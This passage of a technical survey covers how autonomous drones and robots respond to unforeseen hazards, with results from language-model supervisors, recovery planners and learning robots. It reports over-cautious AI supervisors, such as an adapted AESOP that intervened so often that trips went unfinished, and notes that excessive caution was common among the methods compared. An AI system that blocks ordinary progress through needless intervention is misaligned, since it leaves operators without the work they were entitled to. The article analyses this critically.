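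- Probing: it circles to photograph the tent from several sides. Marron and colleagues describe a factory vehicle that nudges an unknown box to see whether it is empty, which would be a bad idea with a tent.
- General knowledge: tents stay where they are, but people can walk out of them without warning.
- Reflection: after two abandoned descents, the software registers that it is repeating itself and stops trying.
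- Look-ahead: it simulates the rest of the flight and finds enough charge to hover for three minutes and still reach another site.
- Alternatives: its designers have already approved a second site, on a hospital roof.
- Help and negotiation: it sends a picture to the clinic's staff, who offer to clear a corner of the car park in two minutes. The drone waits, although this breaks its delivery schedule.
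- Sharing: it reports the tent to every other drone bound for the clinic. A similar report might have kept the second Amazon drone away from the crane in Arizona.

Marron and colleagues compiled the list from discussions with scientists and professionals and extended it after a student workshop, but they did no experiments. Their main illustration is footage of drivers in Japan in 2011 who turned round in front of a tsunami, some of them probably copying the cars ahead. People can clearly respond well to events they have never encountered, but this is weak evidence that software with these rules would.

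The rules also leave someone to define which sensor readings count as "danger" or "not understood", which is the hardest part. A sensible rule can be wrong for a particular machine. Slowing down is usually safe for a car, but a drone flying with a strong tailwind can need more thrust to slow down than it can produce.

### A language model that chooses among prepared plans

Large language models are one source of the general knowledge on this list, since their training text covers tents, fires and cranes. However, they are slow, and a drone keeps moving while it waits for an answer. AESOP, which Sinha and colleagues built in 2024, was an early attempt to use that knowledge despite the delay. It works in four steps.

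1. An object detector turns the camera image into short descriptions of what is visible and where.
2. A small language model converts the descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If the embedding is too far from those stored on ordinary flights, the software flags an anomaly.
3. A large language model reads the description and picks an answer: carry on, or switch to one of the recovery plans that engineers have prepared.
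4. While the large model works, a planner keeps all of those plans possible.

For the last step, the planner calculates a path to each recovery site and requires the first K commands to be the same on every path. The drone can follow this shared stretch without committing to a site. In practice, it slows down. Sinha and colleagues prove that if such paths exist at the start and the answer arrives within K steps, the drone stays within its stated limits and reaches the chosen site on time.

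The drone reached the chosen site in all 500 simulated scenarios, compared with 23 percent when its planner kept a fallback available but ignored the delay, and 15 percent when its planner looked for a recovery path only after the danger was known. These figures measure whether the drone could carry out the language model's choice, not whether the choice was right.

The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. Sinha and colleagues timed real queries from a drone's computer, instructing the models to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. They tested answer quality separately, using written descriptions of anomalies that an air taxi might meet.

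| Model | Hazards recognised | Harmless anomalies treated as hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, immediate answer | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 82% | 28% |
| GPT-4, immediate answer | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, step by step | 89% | 10% |

GPT-4 took longer to answer when it reasoned first, but it recognised far more hazards. These models are long out of date, though later systems have the same trade-off between speed and accuracy.

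The drone also responds to a hazard only if the fast detector flags it first and the large model then recognises it. If the detector flags 95 percent of hazards and the model recognises 89 percent of those, the drone responds to about 85 percent. False alarms are a problem too, because something new is not necessarily dangerous. In a driving simulation, a version of the detector that worked directly on camera images raised false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary scenes, and on 57 percent when the routes were missing from its stored images.

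Language-based detectors are also poorly suited to forces and motion. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) reports that AESOP's detector distinguished states poorly from a robotic crane's raw measurements, so the researchers first translated joint speeds into words such as "slow" and "very fast". A drone would still need a separate estimator for wind.

### Reasoning before the alarm

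One way to avoid the delay is to do the slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. FORTRESS, a successor to AESOP from the same group, does this (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025, *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*). During normal flight, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, periodically searches for possible landing points, and the software stores their coordinates. Another model lists general dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

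For each danger, the software then sets a threshold using descriptions of scenes known to be safe. A new scene counts as unsafe if its embedding is closer to that of the danger than the embeddings of nearly all the safe scenes are. A ladder or a person alone counts as safe, but a person on a ladder counts as unsafe. When an alarm sounds, the planner routes the aircraft to a stored landing point, avoiding the unsafe places, without waiting for a large model.

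With the best of three embedding models, this method reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe scenes) of 90 percent on data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. With the other two, it reached 73 and 66 percent. The best of three large models queried on the spot reached 87 percent. The embedding model that gave the 90 percent was the worst of the three on a set of boat scenarios, at 72 percent. An engineer has to choose the embedding model before knowing what the drone will encounter, so 90 percent is an optimistic figure.

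The models also made different kinds of error, which the averages don't show. The best embedding model missed 18 percent of the hazards in the construction room. OpenAI's o4-mini, answering on the spot, missed none but wrongly flagged 30 percent of the safe scenes. Where a false alarm leads only to a short detour, o4-mini would be the better choice if there is time to query it.

Stored answers can also go out of date. For example, an empty roof may have people on it a minute later. *Steins;Gate Drive* (2026) handles this for self-driving cars by attaching conditions to each of the language model's forecasts. A fast supervisor checks the conditions at every step and substitutes a simple calculated action as soon as the forecast becomes invalid. For drones that must land in an emergency, *A Multimodal Large Language Model-Driven Framework for Context-Aware UAV Emergency Landing Site* (2026)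 first uses a lightweight image model to discard clearly unsuitable ground, so the large model assesses only the difficult candidates. It also proposes preparing a regional map of landing risks in advance.

### Choosing a roof, a road or a back garden

In *Drones that Think on their Feet*, Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) used a detailed simulated city to test how well newer models choose when nobody has prepared the options. Conventional software finds flat surfaces below the drone, and a vision-language model ranks up to five of them. The drone flies to the best one, and the model checks it again from above before the drone descends.

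In two scenes with one clear roof and one cluttered roof, the drone landed safely every time with OpenAI's GPT-5. Ortiz and colleagues then started it from 20 points spread across the city, where there was often no obvious choice, and 15 of the 20 landings were safe. With so few trials, the true rate of safe landings could plausibly be between about 51 and 91 percent.

Two of the five failures were landings on roofs crowded with ventilation equipment, and two were on a highway. In the fifth, the drone used up its ten attempts after the model mistook pipes for birds and rejected a clear roof to protect them. In one of the highway flights, the model noted the risk of oncoming traffic but still ranked the road first, and the drone went back to it several times as cars came and went. The reflection principle is meant to break this sort of loop.

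The instructions also required the model to rank the surfaces even if none was safe, so it could not ask for help at that stage. When no recovery works, *Recova* (2026), a system for robot arms, asks a person to demonstrate one and adds the demonstration to its training data. A robot arm can usually wait for someone to arrive, but a drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts.

The clearest evidence for broad knowledge comes from a delivery task. In *See&Say*, Ghazanfari and Wei (2026) tested how well systems could judge whether a marked pad in a garden was safe for dropping a package. A detector limited to ten standard kinds of object was right 48.3 percent of the time. With a complete list of the objects in each scene, which no designer would have in advance, it was right 91.6 percent of the time. Their system, in which OpenAI's o3 model extends the list and judges the scene, was right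 97.5 percent of the time. It also caught cases that no list would cover, such as people standing around the pad without touching it.

The 120 images came from only three scenes in suburban Virginia, so they are weak evidence of how often the system would fail elsewhere. The system is also too slow to run continuously, and Ghazanfari and Wei suggest running it about every 15 seconds. A child can run onto the pad between checks, so a faster detector still has to monitor the pad during the drop.

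### When help does harm

A language model can also make a working system worse. In *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation*, Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues (2026) flew a simulated drone through an indoor course marked with lines and QR codes, first with intact markers and then with half the codes unreadable. Conventional software kept the drone stable, while a vision-language model suggested where to go. The drone slowed down while the model was working. If the drone had passed a junction by the time the answer came, it flew back to where it had taken the picture.

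| Model | Average delay | Success, intact markers | Success, damaged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 100% | 0% |
| Moondream 2 | 0.7 s | 0% | 16.7% |
| Llava-Llama3 | about 3 s | 80% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 5.6 s | 100% | 78.6% |

The slowest model did best because the drone had a safe way to wait for it. With the fastest model, the success rate on the intact course fell from 100 percent to zero, and only 14.5 percent of the model's replies were in the required format. Sodre and colleagues say only that they ran at least five trials of each combination, so the percentages are rough, but these differences are too large to be due to chance alone.

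*AutoAgent0* (2026) measures a less obvious drawback in a driving simulator for rare situations. A rule-based checker examines every path that an ordinary driving model proposes. If none passes, Anthropic's Opus 5 picks a manoeuvre from a library that includes braking, creeping forward, going round an obstacle and reversing. The checker tests that manoeuvre too and, if the manoeuvre fails, reports why so that Opus 5 can try again. The researchers added the parts one at a time.

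| Version | Trips completed | Collisions per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the checker and a cautious fallback | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a corrected picture of the surroundings as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The last step completed more trips but nearly tripled the collisions, because a car that moves round an obstacle can hit something that a stationary car would not. An operator who cares most about avoiding collisions should stop at the third version. Choosing manoeuvres at random gave 73.0 percent completion and 0.210 collisions, so the language model's choices helped.

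The same researchers adapted AESOP to their simulator, where it reduced the share of trips completed from 63.8 to 48.8 percent. They suspect that it intervened too often for the car to make progress. This is weak evidence against AESOP itself, which was designed for other tasks. All six rival methods in that comparison completed fewer trips than the driving model did without supervision, so too much caution seems to be a common problem.

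### Learning on a forest path

A robot can also learn things as it operates that were not in any model beforehand. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) tried this with a four-legged robot in a real forest, with no map and no wireless connection. In the first task, it had to cross about 30 metres of ground with trees, hollows and holes hidden under leaves.

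The CogRun software trains a robot to turn what it sees, and the state of its own body, into movement commands. It rewards stable, quick progress away from obstacles and subtracts points whenever a safety controller intervenes. For each round of training, it selects past experiences that resemble the present situation, occurred recently or occur often. In a harder second task, on a path of stones and packed dirt, the commands were accelerations of the body, sent 20 times a second.

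The safety controller does not learn. It takes over if the robot comes within 1.2 metres of an obstacle, or if its body rises or sinks more than 15 cm from its normal height of 30 cm. CogRun stores what this controller does and uses it to make the learned commands safer near those limits:

command = (1 − η) × learned command + η × command from stored safety actions

Here η is 0 well inside the limits and rises to at most 1 as the robot approaches them.

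On the second task, CogRun completed 19 of 20 consecutive trips without a fall or collision. Three rival systems, which also pair a learner with a safety controller, completed 10, 10 and 11, and each fell six or seven times. (The published table prints the last figure as 118 out of 20, but the nine failures it lists leave 11.)

CogRun's one failure was in a "dead zone", a place the robot can walk into but where the ground is too difficult for it. The safety limits cover distance and body height, and neither identifies such ground in advance. The protection worked for the dangers its designers had listed but missed this one, which they had not turned into a limit.

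Cai and colleagues report clear improvement within tens of attempts, which is quick for a learning robot but helps only with conditions that recur. The first time the robot meets a condition, it depends on its safety controller. A legged robot also has an easier fallback than a drone, since it can usually stand still.

### How much time there is to reason

A slow model costs a drone distance in the same way as a slow pilot. If the model takes t seconds to answer, a drone flying at speed v covers v × t in the meantime, so it must notice the problem from at least

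d = v t + v² / (2(a − D))

away. The table uses the braking drone from the earlier examples, with a = 6 m/s² and a tailwind that adds 1 m/s², and the delays that the studies above measured.

| What the drone waits for | Delay | Distance needed at 2.5 m/s | Distance needed at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP's fast detector | 0.05 s | 0.8 m | 10.5 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.8 s | 10 m | 48 m |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 5.6 s | 15 m | 66 m |
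| GPT-5 | 25.8 s | 65 m | 268 m |

At 10 m/s, a drone whose sensors reach 100 metres could not wait for GPT-5. It would do better to brake as soon as the fast detector raises an alarm and query the model while hovering. The drone then uses battery charge during the delay instead of covering distance, and the time available depends on whether it can safely wait.

| Event | Time to decide |
|---|---|
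| Gust at the corner of a building | 0.5 s |
| Cable 3 m above a drone that is climbing at 3 m/s | 0.7 s |
| Aircraft 60 m away, closing at 20 m/s | 3 s |
| Crane 100 m ahead of a drone flying at 10 m/s | 9 s, or minutes if the drone stops |
| Wind that pushes the drone along at 3 m/s, with 30 m of clear space | 10 s |
| Closed landing pad, with 5 minutes of charge and another site 2 minutes away | 3 minutes |

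Of the language models timed here, only Moondream 2 could answer comfortably within the three seconds the aircraft leaves, and its replies were too unreliable to act on. Controllers, filters and fallbacks therefore have to handle the first three events. A model that takes 3.8 seconds could help with the other three. GPT-5 is fast enough only for the closed pad and the crane, and for the crane only if the drone stops first.

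A complete decision can also take several answers. The safe landings reported by Ortiz and colleagues took an average of 2.2 rounds of two questions each, so the drone would spend nearly two minutes waiting for GPT-5. Faster models will answer in time for more events, but even a one-second answer would come too late for the cable.

### An error rate that nobody can measure

Apart from the delay, the main objection to these models is that nobody knows how often they are wrong. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 independent events without an error. Nobody can draw a fair sample from kinds of event that haven't been listed, and researchers had already thought of the burning landing pads and blocked roads in these tests.

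Butler and colleagues add that a neural network may satisfy a constraint throughout training but violate it in a new situation. Engineers who buy a model as an online service cannot examine how it fails. If the provider updates the model, earlier test results may no longer apply, and if the connection drops, the system gets no answer.

Designers have good reason to restrict a model with no proven error rate to options that other software has checked, because this rules out many of the worst mistakes. Even a wrong choice by AESOP's language model sends the drone to a site it can reach without breaking its stated limits. But the checks cover only what their designers wrote down. The highway in the simulated city was flat and within reach, so it would have passed any check that did not include traffic.

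In the most ambiguous cases, a person is often the best available check. The three minutes above a closed landing pad are enough for a model to suggest another site and for a pilot to look at the picture and approve the site. If the pilot doesn't answer in time, the drone can go to the site its operator approved before take-off.
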